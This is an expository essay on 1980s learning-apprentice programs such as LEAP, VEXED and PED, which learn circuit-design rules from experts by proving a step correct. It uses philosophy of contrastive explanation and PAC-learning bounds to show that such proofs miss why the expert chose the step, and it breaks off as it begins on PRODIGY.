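# Explaining why an expert's action works versus why the expert chose it

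## Two questions about one step

A learning apprentice is a program that assists an expert at work and learns from the steps the expert takes. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher, proposed such programs as a field of study in a lecture at the 1983 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and two papers at the 1985 conference described working projects. In *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins called the idea perhaps the most significant new development of that meeting, though more for its method than for its science. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the period, had often relied on interviews to collect specialists' knowledge. An apprentice could gather it during ordinary use by watching a specialist solve a problem and interrupting with a question when it could not follow.

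We can ask whether an expert's step works, and why the expert chose it over other steps that would also have worked. These questions are easy to confuse because a good answer to the first sounds like an answer to the second. LEAP, the circuit-design apprentice that Mitchell and two colleagues presented in 1985, could prove that a designer's circuit was correct, but it did not explain why the designer had preferred that circuit to other correct ones.

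### Three circuits for one function

Suppose a designer needs a circuit that computes (a OR b) AND (c OR d), where each input is 0 or 1. The output should be 1 whenever at least one of a and b is 1 and at least one of c and d is 1. She works in static CMOS, the usual way to build digital logic in silicon, where the basic gates all invert. A two-input NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, takes four transistors. An OR gate takes six because it is a NOR gate followed by an inverter. Here are three circuits she could use.

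| Circuit | Gates | Transistors | Inverting stages | Cell types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two OR gates and an AND gate | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| B | three NOR gates | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| C | an OR-AND-invert gate and an inverter | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Transistors are a rough guide to area. Inverting stages, counted along the path from input to output, are a rough guide to delay. Cell types are the different ready-made gates the circuit draws on, and fewer of them means less to lay out and check. (All three measures are crude; wiring and transistor sizes matter as well.)

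She picks B.

Verification is checking that a step meets its specification, by proof or by test. A test is easy here because four signals have only sixteen combinations, and a program can try them all. A proof needs a domain theory, meaning the facts and rules from which a program can prove things about its subject. For circuit B, the domain theory can consist of just the definition of a NOR gate and De Morgan's law, by which NOT(p OR q) equals NOT p AND NOT q. One NOR gate outputs NOT(a OR b), and another outputs NOT(c OR d). The last gate combines these into NOT(NOT(a OR b) OR NOT(c OR d)), which equals (a OR b) AND (c OR d) by De Morgan's law after cancelling the double negations.

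C's OR-AND-invert gate outputs NOT((a OR b) AND (c OR d)), and the inverter flips this to (a OR b) AND (c OR d), which proves C correct. A needs almost no proof because its gates copy the formula. The program would have had an equally valid proof of correctness whichever circuit she picked, so the proof of B cannot set B apart from A and C.

Explanation-based learning makes the loss permanent. The method proves why one example is an instance of a concept, then builds a general rule from only the features that the proof used. The proof of B used the form of the goal and the behaviour of NOR gates, but not the fact that the signals were a, b, c and d. The program can therefore substitute any signals and get a useful general rule from one example: two NOR gates feeding a third will build anything of the form (w OR x) AND (y OR z). But the proof did not use the cell count either, so the rule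 omits that too. If she chose B because it needs only one type of cell, generalizing the example discards her reason.

A program that had watched three designers, one for each circuit, would hold three sound rules for the same goal. It would still lack control knowledge, which is knowledge of which permitted step to choose. For example, it would not know to use the all-NOR circuit when cell types are scarce. It could not derive this from the small domain theory above, because Boolean algebra does not rank circuits. Adding transistor counts to the theory would let the program prove that B is smaller than A and C is smaller than B, but somebody has to supply the measure to rank by.

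### Rather than what?

Contrastive explanation, a tool from the philosophy of explanation, fits this gap. It explains why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative, called the foil. Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the observation that a cause can explain an event relative to one foil but not another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought. India's lack of food reserves may explain that.

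The explanation of the designer's choice depends on which foil B is compared with. A circuit of three NAND gates has the same layout as B and matches it on every measure in the table (12 transistors, 2 stages, 1 cell type), but it is incorrect. When a and c are 1 and b and d are 0, it outputs 0 instead of 1. B's correctness is enough to explain why the designer chose it over this circuit, but not why the designer chose it over A or C, which are also correct.

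Lipton argues that they explain nothing by using an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Lewis held that to explain such a contrast, one must cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil. The invitation from Monash qualifies, since it could hardly have brought him to Oxford. But Lipton points out that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, yet it would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton therefore requires a difference, meaning a cause of what happened that has no counterpart on the side of the foil. The correctness of B is like the Monash invitation in the case where Oxford also invited Lewis. It played a part in her choice, but A and C were also correct, so it doesn't explain why she chose B rather than one of them.

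Lipton's condition also rules out speed, as the table measures it, as an explanation of B rather than C, because both have two inverting stages. A foil rules out shared features even for someone who knows little about the two cases because, as Lipton points out, the question holds fixed every similarity between them, including those the questioner has not noticed.

Even if the program could deduce her choice from premises about what she wanted and knew, it might not explain why she made that choice rather than another. Lipton argues that a deduction of an event may leave such contrasts unexplained. The usual deduction of why the mercury rose in a thermometer explains why it rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than broke the glass, because it assumes that the glass held. In the circuit case, one could deduce B from the premise that she would use only NOR gates, but explaining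 why she took B rather than C requires explaining why she would use only NOR gates.

Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question with three parts, which are a topic (what happened), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives) and a relevance relation (the sort of thing that counts as a reason). If the question is why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. If it is why he ate the apple rather than refused it, the answer has to give his motives. On this account, an answer is good partly to the extent that it favours the topic over the rest of the contrast class. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely at first. Learning that the designer wanted a correct circuit leaves them equally likely, but learning instead that she wanted as few cell types as possible gives B all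 the probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's objection that van Fraassen puts no limit on what the relevance relation may be. If the relation is "astral influence", for example, the positions of the stars explain the hour of a man's death. Van Fraassen can answer that accepted science rules out astral influence. That reply helps less with the designer, because B differs from A and C in many respects that no science rules out. It is the only one of the three made of identical gates, the most regular to draw, and the only one with exactly twelve transistors. A program that searched for differences would find all of these. The relevance relation still has to be restricted to the differences that led her to choose B.

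### A reason for the circuit and the designer's reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or help to justify an act, from motivating reasons, the reasons for which someone does it. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. But a corrupt minister could introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing child obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, but she would not have acted on it.

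"B is correct" is a normative reason for using B. It may well be one of the designer's motivating reasons too, since she presumably wouldn't have used a circuit she thought was wrong. But correctness justifies A and C just as fully, and it would still justify B if she had picked it because it was the last circuit she drew. When researchers on learning apprentices write about justification, they generally mean normative reasons. The other apprentice that Dietterich and colleagues describe, built for an expert system at the oil-services company Schlumberger, attached a justification to each rule so that the program could identify which rule might be at fault after a wrong answer. Those justifications are grounds for believing a rule, but they don't explain why an expert would use one rule before another.

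Someone can also have several good reasons and act on only one. In the encyclopedia's example, which goes back to an argument of Donald Davidson's, a person has two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but does it for only one of them. The designer may know that B has fewer transistors, stages and cell types than A but have cared only about the cell types, and the table would be the same whichever of these the designer cared about.

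When an expert is mistaken, her reason for acting can be entirely separate from the facts that favour the action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so his belief explains the killing, but no such fact favours it. Philosophers disagree about whether a false consideration is a reason or only an apparent one, but that matters little here. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that her cell library has no OR-AND-invert gate, and chooses B over C for that reason. A program with a true domain theory and sound rules of inference can never prove that the gate is missing, because it can prove only what is true. However much information it has about circuits, it cannot derive her reason without information about her.

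### Measure, weight and options

Someone who asks why she took B may want any of three things, and an answer to one can leave the others untouched.

One is the measure she cared about. Her preference for B over A doesn't reveal it, because B is better by six transistors, two stages and one cell type, and any of these would have been enough. Lipton lists this among the questions his account leaves open: what to require of an explanation when several differences favor the same option, or when they favor different ones. Her preference for B over C is more informative. Somebody who looked only at transistors would have chosen C, and B and C have the same number of stages. That leaves cell types, or some measure that is not in the table, such as how regular the layout is.

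Her choice also depended on how much weight she gave each measure. Most designers care about more than one. If she cared about both transistors and cell types, she accepted two extra transistors to save a cell type. The extra transistors were a reason against B. In the encyclopedia's terms, she was still guided by that reason if she gave it some weight, even though she did not act for it. A colleague who cared about the same two measures but minded the extra transistors more would have built C. Knowing which measures a designer cares about is therefore not enough to predict which circuit she will pick. Picking B shows only that saving a cell type was worth at least two transistors to her. Researchers on reward inference, which estimates an agent's aims from its behaviour, try to calculate such weights.

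Finally, there is her choice set, the options she had in mind. The last two paragraphs assumed that she considered C. Perhaps she did not, because designers often start from the gates they use every day and stop at the first improvement. In that case she chose between A and B, and her choice fits a person who cares only about transistors and would have been glad to hear of C. The contrast class and the choice set can differ in this way because the person who asks the question fixes the first and the person who acted fixes the second. If asked why she took B rather than C, this designer can only answer that C never occurred to her. Van Fraassen calls a reply that denies something the question took for granted a corrective answer. Here it is the most useful answer she could give, because it keeps the questioner from inferring that she prefers uniform cells.

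This difference matters in practice for a program meant to help with the next circuit. The two designers' first circuits were identical, and so were the proofs. But when they see C, the designer who wanted a single cell type keeps B, while the one who wanted few transistors and had overlooked C changes her mind.

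## LEAP in 1985: proving that a circuit step is correct

LEAP's builders used the three-NOR circuit that our designer picked to explain their method. LEAP was an addition to VEXED, a digital circuit editor that a group at Rutgers University was developing. In VEXED, the designer states what a circuit must do, and the circuit starts as a single empty box, called a module. Each step splits a module into smaller ones with their own specifications, until only basic parts remain.

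An implementation rule gives VEXED one correct way to split a module. For example, when an output depends on an earlier input, one rule adds a memory to hold that input and a second module to compute the output from it. When the designer selects a module, VEXED lists every rule whose conditions fit. She can pick one for VEXED to carry out, or ignore the list and draw the circuit herself. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) proposed learning from the cases where she draws her own. The module's specification and her circuit form one training example, with no extra work for her.

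In the paper's example, the module must compute (a OR b) AND (c OR d). VEXED suggests AND and OR gates (circuit A of the last section), but the designer enters three NOR gates instead. LEAP's record is better evidence about her choice than the finished circuit alone, because it shows that A was on her screen and that she rejected it. At least A, then, was in her choice set. However, the learning method uses only the circuit she entered.

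### Proving the three NOR gates correct

A specification in VEXED gives the function, when each signal must be ready, and each signal's encoding, which is how voltages represent its values. The usual encoding is high voltage for TRUE and low for FALSE, but a specification can ask for another. The proof has to cover the encoding because a gate responds to voltages, and a NOR gate computes NOR only under the usual encoding. Suppose low voltage meant TRUE throughout the circuit. A NOR gate's output is high only when both inputs are low, so it would be FALSE only when both inputs were TRUE, and the gate would compute NAND. Three of these gates would compute (a AND b) OR (c AND d), the wrong function that ruled out the NAND circuit in the last section.

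LEAP's verification starts at the output and carries the timing and encoding requirements back to the inputs. For each gate, the program works out what the inputs must satisfy for the output to meet its requirement, and this becomes the requirement on whatever feeds the gate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output must be ready 50 nanoseconds after a clock tick and each NOR gate takes 10. The two signals in the middle must then be ready by 40 nanoseconds, and a, b, c and d by 30. The program traces the encoding back the same way. If high must mean TRUE at the output and the gates are to act as NOR gates, high must mean TRUE at all four inputs. If the specification guarantees that the inputs arrive in time and in that encoding, this part of the proof is finished.

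Next the program composes the circuit's function from the functions of its gates, as in the last section's proof of circuit B. Dietterich and colleagues print the result with each operator in front of the things it applies to, as in the programming language Lisp:

(NOT (OR (NOT (OR a b)) (NOT (OR c d))))

This expression describes the circuit the designer drew. The program transforms it into the specification of what the module has to do, (AND (OR a b) (OR c d)), using rules that never change an expression's value.

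| Expression | Rule that produced it |
|---|---|
| (NOT (OR (NOT (OR a b)) (NOT (OR c d)))) | composing the three gates |
| (AND (NOT (NOT (OR a b))) (NOT (NOT (OR c d)))) | De Morgan's law |
| (AND (OR a b) (NOT (NOT (OR c d)))) | cancelling a double negation |
| (AND (OR a b) (OR c d)) | cancelling a double negation |

The derivation confirms the circuit's function and leaves a record of which rule acted on which part of the expression, and LEAP learns from that record. Testing all sixteen combinations of inputs would have confirmed the function just as well, and perhaps faster, but it would not have produced this record.

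### From one proof to a rule

Without a theory, someone looking at this single example could not tell which of its features matter, such as the four inputs, their names, or the AND at the top of the specification. The transformations in the table determine which of these the rule has to keep. De Morgan's law applies to the NOT of an OR of any two expressions. Each cancellation requires one of those two expressions to begin with a NOT, which pairs with the NOT that De Morgan's law introduced. The names of the signals don't matter, so the inputs could also be outputs of modules that nobody has designed yet.

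The transformations did not look inside (OR a b) or (OR c d) either. The same three steps turn (NOT (OR (NOT r) (NOT s))) into (AND r s), whatever r and s are. The two ORs are in the rule because of the gates that the designer drew, since a NOR gate computes the NOT of an OR. If she had put inverters in front instead, the same derivation would have given a rule for building any AND. LEAP's rule for her circuit is the one from the last section with conditions on timing and encoding added:

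IF the function to implement has the form (AND (OR w x) (OR y z)), and the signals meet the timing and encoding requirements, THEN one way to implement it is to feed w and x to one NOR gate, y and z to another, and the outputs of both to a third.

Finding the conditions of such a rule is harder when the proof is longer. The usual technique, goal regression, starts from a general statement of the goal and works backwards through the proof, computing at each step the least that must have been true beforehand, which logicians call the weakest precondition. Dietterich and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that stacks blocks. Suppose the goal is that nothing should be on top of block C, and the last action was to lift block x off block y. The goal holds afterwards if y was C, or if C was already clear. In circuit design the weakest precondition is usually an either/or of this kind, which is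 too weak to make a useful rule. Mahadevan, in a companion paper at the same conference, used the designer's example to pick which of the alternatives to keep. Her circuit therefore gives the program a step to check and also shows which kind of case came up, but her reasons for drawing it don't affect the result. The method needs only a theory in which it can verify a step. Mahadevan's second example came from calculus, where the program learns from one instance that the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

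Dietterich and colleagues add that the quality of the rule depends on the generality of the proof. Ellman (1985), in *Generalizing Logic Circuit Designs By Analyzing Proofs of Correctness*, gives an example with a larger circuit, a register that stores four bits. Depending on a two-bit control code, the register keeps the bits, rotates them left or right, or loads new ones. Ellman's program first replaces constants in the register's specification with variables, so that each output can take its value from any position, after any delay, under any code. This is too general, because the register always takes exactly one time step. The program then passes the new specification back through the proof that the original register was correct. The proof uses the rule that the output of a flip-flop, the part that stores a bit, equals its input one time unit earlier. This rule fixes every delay at one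 step. No rule in the proof fixes the positions or the control codes, so they stay variable, and the program produces a design that can perform any rearrangement of four bits.

But Ellman's program can generalize only what the proof leaves open, so it cannot get from four bits to five. The specification does not include the register's length as a quantity, so there is no constant to replace, and the proof treats each of the four stages separately. A person who understood the register would probably see at once that a fifth stage works like the other four.

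In both programs, everything in a new rule already followed from the program's theory. As Dietterich and colleagues put it, a system that uses explanation-based learning already knows the result in principle, and learning makes that knowledge explicit and quick to apply. LEAP could have derived the NOR rule without the designer's example, but it could also have derived rules for any number of pointless circuits, such as one with a pair of inverters on every wire. The designer chose one correct circuit out of all these, which is some evidence that it is worth having. Because each rule began with a circuit that a designer chose, a collection of such rules reflects experts' preferences to some degree. But when the next designer has a module of this form, VEXED will list both the circuit of AND and OR gates and the circuit of three NOR gates, with no indication of which to use.

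### When a technique can be used and when it should be

Mitchell and colleagues designed LEAP with this gap in mind. They separated knowledge of when an implementation technique can be used from knowledge of when it should be used, and intended LEAP to learn only the first. This suited VEXED, whose rules already described permitted steps and left the choice among them to the user.

The 1985 LEAP paper argued that why a circuit is correct and why it is preferable need different explanations. A proof that the three NOR gates are correct involves the circuit, the specification and the theory. An explanation of why they are preferable has to compare them with all the alternatives, because a single better circuit that nobody thought of would make it false to call them the best choice for the module.

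The cost of each alternative is also hard to estimate while the design is unfinished. A rule may split a module into three smaller ones that still have to be designed. If each of these has five possible implementations, the rule can lead to 125 finished circuits, some much better than others. The cost also depends on neighbouring modules. Circuit C in the last section ends in an inverter. If the next module begins with an inverter, the two cancel and a plain wire can replace them, which makes C cheaper than it looked. C is correct whatever its neighbours contain, provided that they respect the agreed timing and encoding.

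The separation also makes it easy to add rules. Suppose VEXED has only the rule for circuit A. The proof of that rule does not mention other circuits, so it is still valid after LEAP adds a rule for circuit B. LEAP can therefore collect rules from many designers, in any order, without having to revise earlier ones. Advice about which circuit to use may need revision each time a circuit is added. "Use A for functions of this form" is sound while A is the only option, but it becomes wrong when a better circuit is available.

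This argument applies to advice that names the best circuit, but not to every kind of knowledge about preference. "B has fewer transistors than A" remains true however many circuits LEAP learns. A program could store comparisons like this, or a method for calculating a circuit's cost, and work out the best circuit each time. LEAP's builders later turned to ranking, and *An Apprentice-Based Approach to Knowledge Acquisition* (Mahadevan, 1993) describes a version of LEAP that learned control rules for ranking. Ranking still requires a measure to compare circuits by, which a proof of correctness does not provide.

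In some subjects the measure is obvious. Mitchell had earlier built LEX, a program for solving integrals, with Paul Utgoff and Ranan Banerji. Dietterich and colleagues point out that LEX's heuristics were stronger than weakest preconditions, because they were meant to describe when a step would lead to a solution faster than any other. LEX could learn such heuristics because speed was its only measure, and it could compare the speed of steps by trying them on practice problems. A circuit designer has several measures to weigh and may weigh them differently from job to job.

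Designers' preferences can change while the proof of a rule stays valid. VEXED's rules described circuits in NMOS, a process that the industry was then leaving for CMOS. An NMOS gate pulls its output low through a network of transistors. These are in parallel in a NOR gate and in series in a NAND gate, which makes the NAND gate larger or slower. NMOS designers therefore had a good reason to prefer NOR gates. Static CMOS adds a second network that pulls the output high, and there the NOR gate's transistors are the ones in series. They are also of the slower type, so CMOS designers tend to favour NAND. The proof in the table is equally valid in both technologies, so LEAP's NOR rule would still be correct in CMOS, but the most likely reason for using it would be gone.

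Correct rules do not make up for a lack of judgement. By 1987, about ten teams of students at Rutgers had used VEXED for a homework assignment, in which each team designed a small circuit such as a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. VEXED then had about fifty rules, all describing legal implementations. Most teams finished, but some of their circuits used far more transistors than necessary. Inexperience was probably part of the cause. Each rule came with a short note on when to use it, and many students found it hard to understand what the rules did. Even an experienced designer who knew the rules well had to think hard to get a good circuit out of the program. VEXED could show how earlier decisions limited the current one, but not how the current one would limit later ones.

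### How much the proof establishes

A proof of correctness can be no better than the theory it uses, and the theory of digital circuits is approximate. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge wherever a wire runs close to another wire or to the silicon beneath it. This charge has to build up or drain away each time a signal changes, which delays the signal, and a change on one wire can disturb its neighbour. A theory that describes gates by their functions and wires as perfect connections leaves out these effects. Similarly, one of the four rules in Ellman's proofs is that two connected wires carry the same value at all times, which Ellman notes ignores propagation delay. Such proofs show only that a circuit would work if its parts behaved exactly as the theory describes.

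Engineers work with approximations all the time, and the designer could have checked her own circuit with the same algebra, but the approximation causes more trouble for a program that generalizes from the proof. Suppose she chose three NOR gates partly because the wires in this corner of the chip are short, so stray capacitance would do no harm. Her circuit works. But the proof doesn't include wire length, so the rule doesn't either, and VEXED may later suggest the same gates for a module that drives a long wire. Generalizing from the proof has now discarded a condition the circuit needs to work, whereas in the last section it discarded her reason for preferring the circuit. An expert who knows things the theory leaves out may well take such conditions for granted, and LEAP would have no way to detect them.

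LEAP learns nothing from a step it cannot prove correct. This protects its rules from designers' mistakes, but a proof can also fail on a correct step, either because the theory lacks a fact the proof needs or because the program did not find a proof that exists. LEAP cannot distinguish these cases from a wrong circuit. The method is most reliable on steps that the theory covers well, which are also the steps that the builders could most easily have written as rules themselves. LEAP would have to ignore a clever circuit that relies on an electrical effect outside the theory, even though such a circuit would be among the most valuable things an apprentice could learn. A less strict program could set aside the parts of the circuit that its theory explains and guess a new rule from the rest. Such rules would rest on trust in the designer, so the program could no longer guarantee that every rule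 follows from the theory.

Even when a step can be proved correct from the theory, the proof may take too long for interactive use. In 1987, propagating the constraints through a full adder of about twenty modules still took five to ten minutes after each step on a specialized Lisp workstation. That was barely tolerable for a circuit of this size, and the time grew nearly in proportion to the number of modules. A designer who has to wait that long after every decision has some reason to work without the apprentice, which then gets no training examples.

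The 1985 paper presents LEAP as a system under development and reports no trial in which the program learned rules from designers at work. Dietterich and colleagues, reviewing it that year, also called it an ambitious project "still under very active development", and two years later its first version was still not quite finished. The NOR example shows how the learning was supposed to work, and readers can check its algebra by hand. But it doesn't show how often the program could have proved real overrides correct, or how many of the resulting rules a designer would have wanted on the list.

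## LEAP's later rules for ranking correct designs

The later version of LEAP used a second method, called PED, to learn its control rules for ranking designs. It also had verification-based learning, the proof method described in the last section. Mahadevan, Mitchell, Steinberg, Jack Mostow and Prasad Tadepalli report in their 1993 paper that PED also extended a partial theory of circuit cost.

Some true facts about a subject do not follow from a partial theory of it. A theory of circuit cost is likely to have such gaps, because a gate's area and delay depend on the fabrication process and have to be measured. LEAP's proof method could not fill these gaps. Mahadevan introduced PED in *Using Determinations in EBL* (1989) to address the problem of incomplete theories in explanation-based learning.

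### One example and a determination

PED relies on determinations, which Todd Davies and Stuart Russell had proposed for reasoning by analogy. A determination is the knowledge that one feature fixes another, but not of which values go together. The standard example is that nationality determines language, so people of the same nationality speak the same language. If someone who knows only this meets John, an American who speaks English, she can conclude that all Americans speak English.

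The conclusion follows by deduction, even though one person is ordinarily a poor basis for a claim about a nation. If any American spoke a different language from John, two people of the same nationality would speak different languages, which the determination rules out. She also leaves John's height and employer out of the rule, because they aren't part of the determination.

Mahadevan and Tadepalli describe how PED uses this inference in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*. Suppose the theory contains the determination that P fixes Q. From a training example, PED proves that some object A has value B for P and value C for Q. It can then add to its theory the rule that anything with value B for P has value C for Q. If the theory cannot establish both John's nationality and his language, the determination yields no rule.

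An invented example shows how this could work for circuit area. Suppose a program has a theory that a circuit's area is the sum of its gates' areas. It can recognize each type of gate but doesn't know the areas. Its builders give it the determination that gate type fixes area. A designer then finishes a layout, and the program measures one of its two-input NOR gates at 4 units. PED generalizes this to the rule that every two-input NOR gate has an area of 4, so the program can now calculate the area of any circuit made of them, including 12 for the designer's three-NOR circuit. After measuring one OR gate and one AND gate in other layouts, at 6 units each, it calculates 18 for the AND-and-OR circuit. The program can now rank the three-NOR circuit above the AND-and-OR circuit, which no proof of correctness allowed it to do.

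These rules differ in kind from the implementation rules of 1985, which already followed from LEAP's theory. LEAP's theory was consistent with many areas, so the program could never have derived the area of 4, however long it ran. The example supplied new information about circuits. The area rules also stay valid when somebody adds another circuit, unlike advice about which circuit is best.

### How many examples a determination saves

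Mahadevan and Tadepalli measured the value of a determination by comparing how many examples a learner needs with and without it. They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees examples drawn at random and must produce an approximately correct function, one that errs on at most a share ε of future cases drawn the same way. Because an unlucky draw can mislead any learner, it is allowed to fail with a small probability δ.

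What the learner knows beforehand rules out some functions and leaves a space of candidates. The dimension D of this space is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates, so there are 2^D of them. The number of examples that suffices, by a theorem of Balas Natarajan's, is

(1/ε)(D ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

A candidate is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most 2^D bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most 2^D · exp(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate consistent with that many examples errs on at most a fraction ε of cases.

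Suppose a feature sorts circuit modules into 10 classes, and a module's class determines which of 4 cost levels it has. There are then 4^10 candidate functions, and the dimension is 10 log₂ 4, or 20. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × (13.9 + 3.0), or about 169 examples. For comparison, ten student teams that each designed an adder of about twenty modules in VEXED would have produced around 200 modules in total.

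The formula can overestimate how many examples a learner needs. If all ten classes were equally common, a learner would have seen nine of them after about 19 examples on average, and a teacher who could choose the examples would need only ten. The formula gives a higher number because its guarantee has to hold however the examples are distributed, including when several classes are rare but together make up more than a tenth of the cases.

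Without the determination, the learner has no reason to expect similar modules to cost the same. Suppose each module's description takes 20 bits, which allows 1,048,576 different modules. If all are equally likely and the costs follow no known pattern, the learner can only store what it has seen and guess the rest. With four cost levels, it guesses right a quarter of the time. To be right on 90% of all modules, it would have to see about 909,000 of them.

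The saving depends on the exact form of the determination. Mahadevan and Tadepalli allow each person several nationalities and several languages, so their dimensions are larger than the one above. The table applies their formulas to 10 nationalities, 4 languages and 20-bit descriptions of people, with the same ε and δ.

| What the learner knows beforehand | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| People who share any nationality speak exactly the same languages | 308 |
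| People with the same set of nationalities speak the same languages | about 28,000 |
| People who share a nationality have at least one language in common | about 29 million |
| Nothing | about 29 million |

The first claim is too strong. If Giuseppe is both Italian and American, everyone in both countries must speak the same languages as he does. The second claim avoids this by treating each combination of nationalities as a separate class, of which there are up to 1,024. The third sounds the most plausible but hardly helps the learner. Even if everyone had the same nationality and shared one language, each person could still speak any combination of the others, and the learner would have to find out person by person.

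A builder who writes determinations about circuits faces the same problem. "Circuits with the same gates have the same area" is useful, but a program could learn almost nothing from "Circuits that share a type of gate have some measure in common", even though it may well be true.

### Exceptions

Even the useful version has exceptions in real circuits. When a circuit's last inverter cancels with the first one in the next module, as in the last section, the circuit costs less than the same gates do elsewhere. Under a total determination, one such example would lead the program to assign the wrong cost to every circuit of that type.

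Russell proposed two weaker forms of determination, and Mahadevan and Tadepalli analysed both. An extended determination requires some number p of agreeing examples before the learner may generalize. It suits languages, because the exceptions it allows are people who speak another language in addition to the national one. It does not suit cost, because a circuit has only one cost in a given place, so an exceptional circuit has a different cost instead of an additional one. A partial determination is closer to what a circuit designer would need, because it requires only that two random members of a class almost always agree, and the exceptions may take any value.

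Both forms remain learnable in the paper's sense, with the number of examples growing only polynomially with the length of the descriptions, as long as exceptions are few. But the guarantee requires many more examples. For the nationalities in the table, the formula for partial determinations gives about 133,000 instead of 308, even at the strictest setting short of perfect agreement. The formula is an upper bound and probably a loose one. Part of the increase is real, though, because the guarantee also covers learners who often meet exceptions that are rare overall, as a designer who works on one corner of a chip might meet the same exceptional circuit every day.

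### Somebody has to know which features matter

These savings all depend on a person knowing what determines cost. Mahadevan and Tadepalli show that a learner cannot in general get this knowledge from a modest number of examples. If it could discover that way that nationality determines language, it could then use the determination to learn everyone's language from a modest number more. It would have learned languages from a modest number of examples with no prior knowledge, which the count in the table's last row rules out.

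Being told does not fully avoid the limit either, because a teacher would need far too many bits to specify an arbitrary function. The determination can be stated briefly only because the world happens to be regular in this respect and somebody has noticed.

The prior knowledge can be vaguer than a complete determination, however. Suppose the builders don't know which feature determines the cost of a module but can list thirty candidates, each with ten values, and are sure that one of them does. This leaves at most 30 × 4^10 possible functions, and the number of examples that suffices rises only from 169 to 203, so most of the benefit comes from having the list. Mahadevan and Tadepalli also mention that a program could ask an expert which attribute matters, which would be far more useful than asking for one more example.

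The list becomes much less useful when cost depends on several features together. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and if each can have its own cost level, the formula gives over 14,000 examples. Russell found that knowing how the features combine can help. If area depends on a few features, delay on a few others, and cost only on area and delay, a learner who knows this tree has far fewer functions to consider than one who knows only that cost depends on all the features. Finding the right function can still be very hard because the examples don't show the intermediate values, such as area and delay. In the worst case, it is as hard as breaking some well-known ciphers.

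The problem is easier if the learner can choose which cases to ask about. Tadepalli's program TSB, which did this, learned functions with trees of a few dozen nodes to almost 100% accuracy. ID3, a standard program that learns from examples without such knowledge, reached at most 75% on the same data. But each such question from an apprentice would interrupt a designer at work.

A program that has learned which features determine a circuit's area may also not have learned which features the designer cares about. In the invented case above, suppose the program then measures an OR-AND-invert gate and an inverter. It will calculate an area of 10 for circuit C and rank C above B, the three NOR gates that the designer chose. The areas are correct, but the program would still recommend a circuit that she may have considered and rejected, because nobody told it that she might care about the number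 of cell types.

One could instead write a determination about the choice itself, for example that a module's function and the fabrication process together determine which circuit designers prefer. One NMOS designer's choice of three NOR gates would then give a rule for all NMOS modules of that form. Unlike LEAP's NOR rule, it would not carry over to CMOS, where the likely reason for the choice no longer applies. But this determination is false if two designers using the same process choose differently, as our designer and her transistor-counting colleague do. A program that relied on it would generalize from whichever designer's choice it was given first. The builders could add the designer's identity to the features, but with five designers the 10 classes become 50 and the 169 examples become 724. The program would then predict each designer's choices separately, without any information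 about why they differ.

### Which consequence the teacher has in mind

Mahadevan and Tadepalli's discussion of explanation-based learning suggests that the problem remains even when the theory is complete. An example then adds nothing about the subject, but the teacher who supplies it is using a selection of the theory's consequences that suits the problems she usually meets. The theory is too weak to predict which selection she uses, so her examples give the learner new information about her. The PAC formula can be used to calculate how many examples the learner needs.

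Suppose a theory proves three circuits correct for each of 50 functions, and a designer always uses the same one of the three for a given function. She could have any of 3^50 habits. With the same ε and δ as before, 580 examples suffice to predict her choices. A better theory of correctness would not lower this number, because all three circuits are correct for every function.

An assumption about the expert's reasons would reduce the number of examples needed. If the learner knows that she always chooses the circuit that is best on one particular measure out of eight, there are only eight possible habits, and 51 examples are enough. Tadepalli analysed a similar case, for puzzles in which a teacher brings the features to their goal values one at a time in a fixed order. A learner that knows the order can tell which features the teacher was ignoring at each step and generalize accordingly.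 Otherwise it has to search for an order that fits, and eight features have 40,320 possible orders.

The guarantee covers only her choices, however. PAC learning in this form accepts any function that usually agrees with the designer's, even one that contradicts what the learner knew beforehand. Two measures that favour the same circuit on nearly every module are equally acceptable, and the 51 examples may not distinguish them. For instance, she may choose uniform gates because they are easier to draw or because they leave fewer cell types to check. A program that has learned the wrong reason will still predict her well as long as she works as she does now. If her group then buys software that draws irregular circuits with no extra effort, she may switch to circuit C if she wanted easy drawing, but she will stay with B if she wanted fewer cell types to check.

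## PRODIGY: proving that one choice is better than another

A program can prove that one choice is better than another if somebody first defines "better". LEX, Mitchell's integral-solving program, started with legal operators for transforming an integral, such as integration by parts, and had to learn when to use each. Its successor, LEX2, learned this by explanation, taking a solved problem and proving that a particular step had been useful by showing that it lay on a path to the solution.

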